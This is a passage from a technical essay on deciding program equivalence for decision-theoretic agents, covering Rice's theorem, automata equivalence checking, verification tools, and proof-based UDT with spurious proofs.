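The function `halts_within(M_TEXT, x)` runs `M` for at most `x` steps and reports whether it finished, so `S_watch` always halts. If `M` runs forever, the limit stays at 10 and `S_watch` is a copy of `S`. If `M` halts after a billion steps, `S_watch` refuses every offer whose first part is a billion dollars or more, while `S` accepts them. A detector of copies would therefore solve the halting problem even if it only had to handle programs that always halt. The analyst also cannot find the copy by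 looking for a call to `S`, because `S_watch` never calls `S`. The earlier program `S_guarded` works in much the same way, but it searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic instead of running `M`.

Fast programs are no easier to compare. Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*, considered functions computable in time proportional to the square of the input's length. They show that deciding whether two such functions are equal is as hard as deciding whether any given mechanical check succeeds for every whole number.

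Rice had already asked whether his result depended on programs that fail to halt. Some questions become easy when a program always halts. For example, an analyst can learn how such a program responds to an offer of nothing by running it on that offer. But questions about the whole set of numbers it returns stay undecidable. Rice found that this holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

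If the programs might not halt, the problem is harder still. Logicians measure this with the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks problems by how often their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for every" before reaching something that a computer can check:

- "`M` halts" means that there is a number of steps after which `M` has stopped. Problems that need a single "there is" form the class Σ⁰₁.
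- "These two always-halting programs are equivalent" means that for every input, their outputs match. Problems that need a single "for every" form the class Π⁰₁.
- "These two programs are equivalent", with no guarantee of halting, means that for every input and every number of steps in which either program returns a value, there is a number of steps in which the other returns the same value. A "for every" followed by a "there is" puts this problem in Π⁰₂.

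A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it. Endrullis, Hendriks and Bakhshi (2012), in *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects*, showed that several kinds of equivalence are Π⁰₂-complete for expressions of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Under one of these, two expressions are equivalent if replacing one with the other never changes whether the surrounding program finishes. El-Korashy, in *On the Π⁰₂-Completeness of Contextual Equivalence*, discusses the same result for the problem of deciding whether two Turing machines halt on the same inputs. He notes that one way to interpret the result is that the problem would stay undecidable even with an oracle for the halting problem, a device that correctly answers whether any given program halts.

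The extra difficulty appears even with a single agent. Suppose we replace `M()` in `T` with `N(x, y)`, where `N` is any program that receives the offer. The new program is equivalent to `S` exactly when `N` halts on every offer. A halting oracle could check whether `N` halts on any one offer, but there are infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the question of whether a program halts on all inputs one level above the halting problem, so a halting oracle isn't enough to decide it.

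The table compares another program with an agent that always halts. "Yes" means that some procedure eventually confirms the answer whenever it is true.

| Inputs | Does the other program always halt? | Can a procedure confirm equivalence? | Can a procedure confirm a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or finitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None, or finitely many | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| Infinitely many | Yes | No | Yes |
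| Infinitely many | Perhaps not | No | No |

### Running programs before deciding

Even the easy comparisons are easy only for an outside analyst, because an agent can't run itself to the end before it has decided. A table doesn't help either, because the agent would have to run itself on every offer, including the one it is considering, to fill in its own column.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a forum post, argues that no method of learning an agent's choice faster than running its code works for every agent. If a subroutine could tell any agent what it was going to do, a programmer could write an agent that calls the subroutine and then does something else. `contrary()` uses the same construction for halting. The post allows that particular agents can call a subroutine that determines their choice, and then return that choice. But the subroutine then makes the decision,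 so such an agent can't use the result to work out what to decide.

### Choosing which error to risk

A detector that always returns an answer must sometimes be wrong, and its own code is enough to construct a program that it gets wrong:

```
def fooler(x, y):
    if is_copy(FOOLER_TEXT):
        return 3 - S(x, y)
    return S(x, y)
```

If `is_copy` returns `True` for this program, the program does the opposite of `S` on every offer. If `is_copy` returns `False`, the program is a copy. An opponent who knew how an agent's detector worked could build such a program.

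If the designer adds `fooler` to a list of exceptions, the detector's code changes, and somebody could write a new `fooler` for the new detector. Every detector that always returns an answer is wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of exceptions would make it perfect.

The designer can still choose which kind of error the detector makes. Comparing normal forms never accepts a program that isn't a copy, but it misses copies such as `S_loop`. Among programs that always halt, a test on the 1,002,001 offers up to 1,000 dollars never rejects a copy, but it accepts `S_watch` even if `M` halts after a billion steps. A detector could also return "don't know", but an agent that has to act must then either replace the program or leave it alone.

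Which error is worse depends on the problem. Suppose that a doubtful program makes the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If it is a copy and the agent leaves it alone, the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. If its prediction has nothing to do with the agent and the agent replaces it anyway, the agent takes one box and gives up 1,000 dollars. Let p be the probability that the program is a copy. Replacing it is better when

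$$999{,}000\,p > 1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which means that p must exceed 0.1%. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, failing to recognize a twin costs the agent 1, because both defect and get 1 instead of 2. Mistaking an unrelated program for a twin also costs 1, since the agent then cooperates where it should have defected. There, the probability must exceed 50%.

A designer who expects problems like Newcomb's should therefore accept many more false copies than one who expects Prisoner's Dilemmas. This assumes that the agent can assign a sensible probability to a claim such as "`M` never halts". Such a claim is mathematical and already true or false, so ordinary probability theory gives little guidance on what that probability should be.

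### What another program does with the agent's text

The replacement procedure has a similar problem with quoted code. As in the example of the opponent that both hashes and simulates, an analyst must leave the text alone where a program hashes it and replace the result where the program runs it. Automating this would require an algorithm that determines whether any given program runs the text it receives.

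Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule out such an algorithm. As *Rice's theorem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, explains, the theorem covers the answers that a program returns and not the procedure by which it reaches them. For example, anyone can find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. Two opponents can also return the same move in every case when only one of them simulates the agent. But the proof for copies needs only a small change:

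```
def reader(text):
    M()
    return run(text)
```

`M` has no access to `text`, so nothing `M` does counts as running it. The opponent runs the text exactly when `M` halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether an opponent runs the text would again solve the halting problem.

A guarantee that the opponent always halts would help in a single game, because an outside analyst could watch the opponent play. It would not be enough in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no last round, where the opponent also receives the number `n` of the current round:

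```
def patient_reader(text, n):
    if halts_within(M_TEXT, n):
        return run(text)
    return "C" if hash(text) == STORED_HASH else "D"
```

If `M` never halts, this opponent hashes the text in every round, and the analyst should always leave the text unchanged. If `M` halts after a million steps, the opponent hashes the text for 999,999 rounds and simulates the agent from then on. No algorithm can tell, for every `M`, whether the simulation ever begins. The analyst can still run the opponent for any particular round to see what it does.

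### What the theorem leaves open

Some online discussions of decision theory have drawn stronger conclusions from Rice's theorem. The post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* objects to arguments in which one agent analyzes another's source code and finds that it has some property. It correctly points out that no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary programs. It then suggests that one agent therefore couldn't blackmail another, because the first couldn't determine which decision theory the other used, even if the two were clones.

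This doesn't follow. As one reply explained, the theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, a program that consists only of `return 0` obviously halts. Another reply objected that the argument would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. The argument is especially weak for clones, because two agents with identical source code can discover that they follow the same decision theory by comparing their code, even if neither can say which theory it is.

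The post on "couldness" goes further, concluding that an agent's choice is in principle "unknowable" to the agent and everyone else, and that this is what it means to say that the agent could have chosen differently. Its author did not endorse the post when publishing it. Anyone can produce an equivalent algorithm by renaming a variable, but nobody can determine, for every program, whether it is equivalent to the agent's. One step of the post's argument instead claims that nobody can determine which equivalent algorithm to run in place of the agent. A commenter made the same correction, adding that an agent might in practice be able to work out how its own algorithm behaves.

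Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, for instance, the agent knows that `agent2()` returns the same output as `agent()` because this is given as part of the problem. The theorem doesn't prevent the agent from using that fact, or from proving a similar one about some other pair of programs.

Tests of a program's text are also unaffected, because the text is not a property of the function the program computes. Of the five tests for a copy described earlier, only the test for extensional equivalence has no algorithm. The tests for identical text and renamed variables always give an answer, and so does the test for normal forms if the simplifying rules eventually stop applying. A search for a proof of equivalence accepts only real copies if the theory proves only true statements. But it may run forever when no proof exists,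 so the agent has to stop it at some point and treat the program as if it were not a copy.

An analyst could also consider only worlds written in a restricted programming language. A reply to the post on source code pointed out that some languages accept only programs that halt. That restriction alone does not make equivalence decidable, because `S_watch` always halts.

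## Languages and tools for which equivalence can be checked

Some restricted languages do make equivalence decidable, although the cost of checking it varies enormously:

| Language | What its programs can do | Worst-case cost of checking equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean circuits | Combine a fixed number of input bits with "and", "or" and "not" | coNP-complete |
| Deterministic finite automata | Read an input of any length, using a fixed number of internal states | Almost linear in the number of states |
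| Nondeterministic finite automata | The same, with several possible next states at each step | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic pushdown automata | Also store symbols on an unlimited stack and read the top one | At most a tower of exponentials |
| Simply typed lambda terms | Pass functions to other functions, under rules that make every program halt | A tower of exponentials |
| Loop programs without nested loops | Copy numbers, add 1 to them and repeat steps | NP-complete |
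| Loop programs with nested loops | The same, with loops inside loops | No algorithm exists |

Circuits suit an agent whose input has a fixed size. Checking whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in the class coNP. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For circuit equivalence, the proof is an input on which the two circuits differ. The problem is coNP-complete because even checking whether a circuit returns 0 on every input, and so is equivalent to the constant 0, is coNP-complete. Most experts believe that coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

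Real circuits are often much easier to check than the worst case. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), language models rewrite pieces of a chip design as readable code, and a formal checker tests whether each rewrite matches the original. The two final proofs in each run took a combined median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds.

### An automaton and its copy

A finite automaton starts in one of its states and, for each letter of its input, either moves to another state or stays in the same one. Its output depends only on the state it is in when the input ends.

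Suppose two players read the same record of a lamp and then play one Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. In the record, p stands for a press of the lamp's switch and w for a minute without one. The lamp is off at first. The agent cooperates if the lamp is off at the end of the record and defects if it is on. The other player counts the presses, going back to 0 after 3, and cooperates if the count ends at 0 or 2.

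| Automaton | State | Output | Next state after w | Next state after p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Off (start) | C | Off | On |
| Agent | On | D | On | Off |
| Other player | 0 (start) | C | 0 | 1 |
| Other player | 1 | D | 1 | 2 |
| Other player | 2 | C | 2 | 3 |
| Other player | 3 | D | 3 | 0 |

The world program runs both automata on the record:

```
def world(record):
    mine = run_automaton(LAMP, record)
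    theirs = run_automaton(COUNTER, record)
    return PAYOFF[mine, theirs]
```

Records can have any length, so an analyst cannot try them all. In 1971, John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published a method that settles the question anyway. As *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) describes it, the method assumes that the two starting states are equivalent and merges all the states that would then have to be equivalent too:

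1. Put the starting states, Off and 0, in one group.
2. From Off and 0, the letter w leads back to the same pair and p leads to On and 1. Put On and 1 in one group.
3. From On and 1, p leads to Off and 2. Off is already in a group with 0, so that group becomes Off, 0 and 2.
4. From Off and 2, p leads to On and 3, so the other group becomes On, 1 and 3.
5. From On and 3, p leads to Off and 0, which are already together. The letter w never leads to a new pair, so there is nothing left to merge.

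The last step is to check that states in the same group have the same output. Off, 0 and 2 all return C, and On, 1 and 3 all return D, so the two automata make the same move on every record. If state 2 returned D instead, its output would differ from that of Off, which is in the same group, and the automata would disagree on the record pp.

The method is fast because each merge leaves one group fewer. Two automata with six states between them therefore need at most five merges. Hopcroft and Karp store the groups in a structure called a disjoint-set forest, which can find and merge groups in almost constant time on average, as *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) notes. For automata with n and m states that read k different letters, the worst-case running time is

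$$O\big(k(n+m) + 3(n+m)\,\alpha(n+m)\big)$$

where α grows so slowly that it is practically a constant.

The analyst can now replace both automata with each policy under consideration. Always cooperating gives 2 on every record, and always defecting gives 1. Replacing only the agent's automaton would again make defection look better by 1. There are infinitely many other policies, but none of them can do better than always cooperating. With both automata replaced, the players always make the same move, so neither can get more than 2. (As with the thermostat, equal output may still be the wrong relation.)

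### Where decidability ends

A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it cooperates if at least one path through them ends in a cooperating state. An equivalent deterministic automaton can be built by using sets of the original states as its states, but for an original with 20 states it may need as many as 1,048,576. Checking whether two nondeterministic automata are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done with a moderate amount of memory, but most experts believe that it takes exponential time in the worst case.

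*Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018) explains that Hopcroft and Karp's method for checking whether automata are equivalent saves work by skipping any pair of states whose equivalence follows from earlier merges. A stronger version of this idea can give an exponential improvement for nondeterministic automata.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, which lets it, for example, match every closing bracket in its input with an opening one. Researchers found early on that equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic pushdown automata. *Dividing Line between Decidable PDA's and Undecidable Ones* (Fu and Yin, 2014) recounts that the deterministic case stayed open for 30 years until Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable.

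*Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018) describes the amount of computation needed to decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata are equivalent as still far from clear. The best upper bound it reports, due to Colin Stirling, is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the size of the problem. A tower of five 2s already has 19,729 digits. The known lower bound is only that the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, so the computation actually needed may be far smaller than the upper bound.

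Equivalence can always be decided in the simply typed lambda calculus, a small programming language built entirely from functions, but the worst-case time is certain to be enormous. Simplifying a program, called a term, always ends in a normal form, and two terms count as equivalent exactly when their normal forms are the same apart from the names of variables. However, a term can grow enormously while it is being simplified. *The Safe Lambda Calculus* (2009) cites a result by Richard Statman which implies that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide this equivalence.

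Equivalence is undecidable even for loop programs, which are written in a language with only five instructions. Meyer and Ritchie defined the language in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967). One instruction copies a number, one adds 1 to a number, one sets a number to zero, and the other two mark the start and end of a loop. The program sets the number of repetitions before it enters a loop and cannot change it afterwards, so every program halts.

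The agent `S`, which accepts offers of more than 10 dollars, can be written in this language without nested loops. One loop adds `y` to `x`, ten more loops each subtract 1 from the total, and a last loop sets the answer to "accept" if the total is still above 0.

*The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (Tsichritzis, 1970) gives an algorithm that decides equivalence for programs without nested loops, and proves that no algorithm exists once loops can be nested. *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* (Hunt, Constable and Sahni, 1980) shows that the decidable case is NP-complete, which makes it about as hard as comparing circuits. No compiler could translate `S_watch` into a program without nested loops for every `M`, because Tsichritzis's algorithm would then solve the halting problem.

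Beck (1975), in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz*, showed that equivalence stays decidable if the language without nested loops gains an instruction that subtracts 1. These programs translate into Presburger arithmetic, a decidable theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Equivalence becomes undecidable if the language also gains an instruction that adds two numbers, or if it allows even a small number of nested loops.

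Multiplication can make equivalence undecidable. A program can multiply `x` and `y` by adding `y` to a total `x` times, and a program that can multiply can evaluate polynomials. For any two polynomials p and q, we can write a program that returns 0 if they have the same value on its inputs and 1 otherwise. This program is equivalent to `return 1` exactly when the equation p = q has no solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

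### Tools for ordinary code

Meyer and Ritchie wrote that the lack of a perfect algorithm is not much of an obstacle to finding one that works on large classes of common programs. Several tools now use algorithms of this kind to check equivalence for ordinary code.

Many of them use a *constraint solver*, which looks for values that satisfy a formula. To compare `S` with `S_short`, a tool can write a formula saying that the two give different answers to the same offer:

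$$(x + y > 10) \neq (x + y > 5 + 5)$$

No offer satisfies this formula, so the programs are equivalent. If one threshold were 90, the solver could return the offer x = 11, y = 0 as a counterexample.

A program with a loop, such as `S_loop`, is harder to express as a formula because the number of repetitions depends on the input. *Bounded checking* writes out the loop's body a limited number of times and ignores any input that needs more repetitions. If the program's numbers also have a fixed number of bits, checking equivalence amounts to comparing two circuits. With a limit of 1,000 repetitions, a tool could prove that `S` and `S_loop` agree whenever `y` is at most 1,000.

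Alive2 is a bounded checker for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. It performs *translation validation*, which means comparing a piece of code before and after the compiler optimizes it, rather than proving the compiler correct for all code. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that running the tool on LLVM's test suite revealed 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had already fixed. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) reports another 21 bugs, found by using the tool on optimizations that involve memory.

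Alive2 checks for *refinement*, meaning that the optimized code does only what the original permits. It doesn't check for strict equivalence because compilers are allowed to change what some code means, as *Alive2 Part 1* (Lopes and Regehr) explains. If the original permits exactly one result for each input, refinement is the same as equivalence. Alive2 misses differences that appear only beyond its loop limit. It also doesn't support optimizations that span several functions, and may report false counterexamples for these, according to its documentation.

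*Regression verification* can handle loops of any length, provided that the two programs are similar, like successive versions of the same software. Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, developed a method that matches each function in one program with a function in the other and breaks the comparison into small steps:

1. The tool starts with pairs of functions that do not depend on other unproved pairs.
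2. Once it has proved that a pair is equivalent, it treats both functions as the same unknown function. It then needs to know only that this function gives equal outputs for equal inputs.
3. If two functions call themselves, the tool assumes that the inner calls agree and checks that the outer calls then agree as well. It can treat loops in the same way by rewriting them as functions that call themselves.

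Godlin and Strichman say that this proves loops and recursive functions equivalent in most practical cases. Strichman and Veitsman (2016) say in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* that the effort depends on how much the programs differ in meaning, not on their size. The method has trouble with functions that do not repeat in step with each other. For example, `S` has no loop that a tool could match with the one in `S_loop`.

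Strichman and Veitsman focus on *partial equivalence*, which requires two programs to give the same output on the same input whenever both halt. The earlier program `T`, which runs `M` and then `S`, is partially equivalent to `S` whether or not `M` halts. Partial equivalence avoids the halting problem, but a program that never halts is partially equivalent to every program, so a decision maker would need separate evidence that a supposed copy halts.

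Language models can also compare programs, but they give a judgment instead of a proof. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. The best scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) used 4,500 pairs of short Python programs that differed by one to five small changes. Five models scored between 55.49% and 99.69%, but one that scored 94.71% could identify the change that altered a program's behavior only 54.44% of the time. Models have more trouble with programs that people wrote independently. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) found that o4-mini scored 97% on pairs produced by automatic changes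 but recognized only 80% of equivalent Python pairs from programming contests. Its answers varied between runs on 18% of 900 pairs. It got 81 pairs wrong in at least two of three runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both also failed on 24 of these, although some of the 81 had incorrect labels. Newer models may do better, but chip designers generally use language models alongside equivalence checkers, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026).

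### Finding copies in a whole world

If the agent and every program in its world belong to a decidable class, a decision maker with enough computing time can find out for certain whether any program is an extensional copy, so it no longer has to weigh the risk of missing a copy against the risk of accepting a false one.

Tools for ordinary code are more limited, because they can fail to prove that two programs are equivalent even when they are. In the chip design project, a failed proof only leaves the original gates in place, which makes the design less compact. A decision maker that leaves an unrecognized copy in place can lose far more, as in Newcomb's problem.

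The checks also compare two given programs, so an analyst has to supply the candidates. The analyst could try every stretch of consecutive lines in the world program, but a 1,000-line program has 500,500 such stretches, and checking them at 2 seconds each would take about 12 days. The analyst would also have to decide which variables to treat as inputs and outputs for each stretch. The search would still miss a copy whose lines are scattered through the program, or one that an interpreter reads as data.

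Some world programs contain no separate copy of the agent's code. In the lamp example, the payoff is always 2 when the lamp is off and 1 when it is on, since the players always make the same move. A two-state automaton can compute this payoff directly from the record. It is equivalent to the whole world program, but neither player appears in it as a separate automaton. An analyst who received only this version would have nothing to replace, even if automata are easy to compare.

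If an agent runs the equivalence checker itself, the checker's guarantee normally doesn't extend to copies of that agent. Suppose programs in some class can obtain their own text and choose what to return based on the result of a test. If a perfect checker for the class belonged to it, `fooler` would belong to it too, and the checker would be wrong about `fooler`. So the checker must lie outside the class, and an agent that contains the checker will normally lie outside it as well. An outside analyst can still use the checker on simpler agents, such as the one in the lamp example, which has only two states and could not run Hopcroft and Karp's method itself.

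## Proving the consequences of an action instead of replacing code

An equivalence checker can only compare programs that somebody gives it, whereas the agent in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* has to find out for itself which parts of the world depend on its choice. Dai assigned this task to the agent's "mathematical intuition", a subroutine he left unspecified because how to handle mathematical uncertainty was an open problem.

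A year later, Slepnev replaced the unspecified subroutine with an explicit algorithm. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "`agent()` = a implies `world()` = u". It goes through every proof up to a maximum length, takes the highest u it has found, and returns the corresponding a:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_utility = None, None
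    for proof in valid_proofs(MAX_LENGTH):
        claim = read_implication(proof)
        if claim is not None:
            action, utility = claim
            if best_utility is None or utility > best_utility:
                best_action, best_utility = action, utility
    return best_action
```

Here `valid_proofs` lists the proofs in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA). `read_implication` returns the action and utility in a proof's last statement if that statement has the right form, and `None` otherwise.

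### How a proof finds the copies

Consider `world2()`, the version of Newcomb's problem where `agent2()` makes the prediction and the replacement procedure ends up with 1,000. A proof about one-boxing can go as follows:

1. Suppose that `agent()` = 1.
2. `agent2()` = `agent()`, so the prediction is 1.
3. The opaque box therefore holds 1,000,000.
4. The choice is also 1, so `world2()` returns 1,000,000.

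If we suppose that `agent()` = 2 instead, the prediction is 2, the opaque box is empty, and `world2()` returns 1,000. The agent finds both proofs, returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

Step 2 needs its own proof, unless we are given that the two programs match. If `agent2()` is a rewritten version of `agent()`, that proof might be an induction like the one for `S_loop`, and it only adds some lines to the longer proof. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, a formal proof of the outcome will "implicitly identify the agent", however the world contains it, so the agent never lists its copies or decides which stretches of code to test.

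A proof can also use connections other than equality. For example, if a contrary predictor returns 3 minus the agent's action, then `agent()` = 1 implies that the predictor returns 2. In the world with the bonus, supposing that `agent()` = 2 leaves the line `bonus = 1` unchanged, so the proof gives the correct value of 3. Quoted code needs no special rule either, because PA can calculate the hash of the agent's actual text and prove that running this text gives the same result as `agent()`. The agent therefore gets the correct values against both the hash reader and the simulator.

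The world program doesn't have to contain the agent's code. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov described a Newcomb program that uses one program for the prediction and another for the choice, while the agent knows its own code in a third form. If the agent can prove that all three are equivalent, it can decide as before.

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov has the agent use the definitions of itself and the world to infer all the ways the world depends on its decision. He calls this *ambient control* because an agent can control its world from anywhere, through whatever follows from statements about its decision. "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere," he writes, and part of its work is to figure out how it exerts control.

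The pair of statements about `world2()` is a *moral argument*, Nesov's term for a statement that justifies an action once the agent has proved it. The agent usually can't infer whether "`agent()` = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1, which also determines what `world2()` returns.

In 2025 Nesov restated the idea for any two programs, even if neither contains the other. One could say that the first program controls the second, or that the second analyzes the first. An account that looks for the agent only as a part of the world would miss, for example, the control the agent has through other people's reasoning about what it might do. However, Nesov thought there was still no satisfactory general account of how one program's behavior influences another's.

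### Missing proofs

Rice's theorem still limits the search, since the agent must give up at some point without knowing whether a proof exists. Suppose that `agent2()` runs a program `M` to the end and then runs a rewritten version of `agent()`. If `M` halts after a billion steps, there is a proof that the two outputs match, but it may need about a billion lines. If `M` never halts, `world2()` never returns, so there is no utility to prove. An agent that gives up after a million lines can't tell which case it is in.

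If the agent can't prove that the prediction matches its action, it can still prove that one-boxing yields either 0 or 1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields either 1,000 or 1,001,000. Neither statement gives a single utility, so the search finds nothing for either action. A designer could instead have the agent look for guarantees of the form "`agent()` = a implies that `world2()` is at least u". The best guarantee is then 1,000 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes, as it does under the replacement procedure.

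Still, finding no proofs is a better failure than missing a copy of the agent's code. An agent that finds no proofs at least has evidence that it doesn't understand its situation, whereas the replacement procedure returns a number for every action whether or not it has found all the copies.

### Reasoning from a false premise

If the agent returns 1, the statement "`agent()` = 2 implies `world2()` = 1,000" has a false premise, so it would be true with any number in place of 1,000. The agent can still use such statements because it looks for ones it can prove, and not every true statement has a proof within its limit.

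Slepnev's argument for this is indirect. Suppose that, well within the limit, PA proved two different utilities for action 2:

1. Returning 2 would then imply a contradiction, so PA could prove that `agent()` does not return 2.
2. In a few more lines, PA could prove that `agent()` = 2 implies `world2()` = 1,000,000,000.
3. The agent would find that proof and return 2, because nothing else promises as much.
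4. PA would have proved a false statement.

So if PA proves only true statements, the agent never finds two utilities for one action, except perhaps in proofs so close to the limit that the extra lines don't fit. The statement it acts on is also true in the ordinary sense, because the agent makes its premise true by returning the action.

One reader wondered why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself, conclude that it won't return 2, and derive a contradiction. The argument assumes that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this, so the agent can't complete the argument.

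The rule for choosing the best action must also stay outside the theory. Another reader wrote a Newcomb-like problem as a list of axioms, one of which ruled out any action with a worse consequence than another. Nesov objected that the agent's own reasoning must not include such an axiom. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, it leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

1. Action 1 implies 1,000,000 and action 2 implies 1,000, so by the axiom the agent does not take action 2.
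2. Since the agent does not take action 2, action 2 implies anything, including 2,000,000.
3. Action 1 is now worse than action 2, so by the axiom the agent does not take action 1 either.
4. But the agent must take one of them.

Slepnev's agent avoids this because choosing the highest utility is something its program does after the search, and not a premise it reasons from.

One commenter noted that Slepnev's argument, like the earlier argument for replacing calls, covers only the action that the agent takes. In the commenter's example, a world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Instead of searching for proofs, the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The module gives 99% to "action 1 implies 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. A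 designer who graded Dai's mathematical intuition by the probability it gave to true statements would therefore find nothing wrong with this module.

### Spurious proofs

Valid proofs can mislead an agent in the same way. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof that an action implies some outcome, but the implication holds only because the agent provably doesn't take the action. Slepnev constructed one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) and credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem.

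In Slepnev's example, the world returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. A separate program hands the agent a proof. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it decides by its own means. Let X be the statement "action 1 implies 5, and any other action implies at most 5". The other program searches for a proof of X and passes on whatever it finds:

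1. If X has a proof, the program finds it, and the agent checks it and takes action 1.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
3. So if X has a proof, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The other program therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. The proof contains no mistake that the agent could have caught.

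Slepnev warned that this can also happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best must work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might find the spurious one first. If the world returns 0 instead of 10 after the calculation, the agent takes the right action, but still because of the spurious proof.

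The 2010 algorithm avoids this trap if its limit is high enough to include the natural proof, because 10 is greater than 5. But the world program doesn't determine how high the limit should be.

### Proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein's version, *proof-based UDT*, has no limit:

```
def UDT(world, agent):
    for outcome in OUTCOMES:
        for action in ACTIONS:
            if provable(agent, action, world, outcome):
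                return action
    return ACTIONS[0]
```

`OUTCOMES` lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, and `provable` reports whether PA proves that the agent's taking a given action implies a given outcome. Because the lists of actions and outcomes are finite, there are finitely many such statements to check. *From halting oracles to modal logic* similarly describes Slepnev's agent as finding all the provable statements in a finite list and choosing the best outcome among them. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, there are eight statements. The algorithm finds no proof that either action leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

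The longer version of Soares and Fallenstein's paper applies the algorithm to blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a virus that costs each of them 150 million dollars, unless the agent pays 100 million to stop it. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The algorithm starts with the best outcome, no blackmail. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but refusing does lead to it, because the researcher would predict the refusal from the code, so the agent refuses.

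The algorithm takes the agent as an argument, so an analyst can also ask it about the options of some other program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a world that returns 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and a program called `const Low` that always returns Low. PA easily proves that `const Low` does not return Med. It follows that "`const Low` returns Med" implies every outcome, including 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it therefore recommends Med, although Med is worth only 2. If it checks High first, it recommends High, but only because of the order. (Putting each action in place of the constant gives the right values of 3, 2 and 1.)

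Soares and Fallenstein ask, without answering, how complex an algorithm must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one. If it isn't, there may be no fact about what would happen if the rock "chose" High, in which case the algorithm has made no mistake.

But excluding rocks would not solve the problem, because PA can verify any finite run. If an elaborate program deliberates for an hour and then returns Low, an analyst who uses proof-based UDT to evaluate the program's options will run into the same spurious proofs. Slepnev said in 2010 that his method covers only an agent's reasoning about itself, and that if agent A reasoned about agent B this way, "it will fail miserably".

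### Applying the search to itself

The algorithm does better when the agent it evaluates is the algorithm itself. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such an agent exists. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the argument that it is safe. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. PA then also proves that a implies the best outcome on the list. The algorithm checks the best outcome first, so it stops there in one of two ways:

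- It returns a, and PA has proved something false.
- It returns another action, which it checked earlier and which also provably implies the best outcome. That implication has a true premise, so the agent really gets the best outcome.

If PA proves only true statements, the agent therefore either gets the best outcome or has no action that PA can rule out. (Soares and Fallenstein's longer paper overlooks the second case and concludes that PA can never rule out an action.)

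This argument depends on the order of the search. In Slepnev's example with 5 and 10, an agent that accepts the first proof it finds can end up with 5. Proof-based UDT first looks for a proof that some action leads to 10, and finds the natural proof for action 2.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea he shared with Nesov, builds the protection into the agent as an explicit rule:

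1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a provable utility for every action. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

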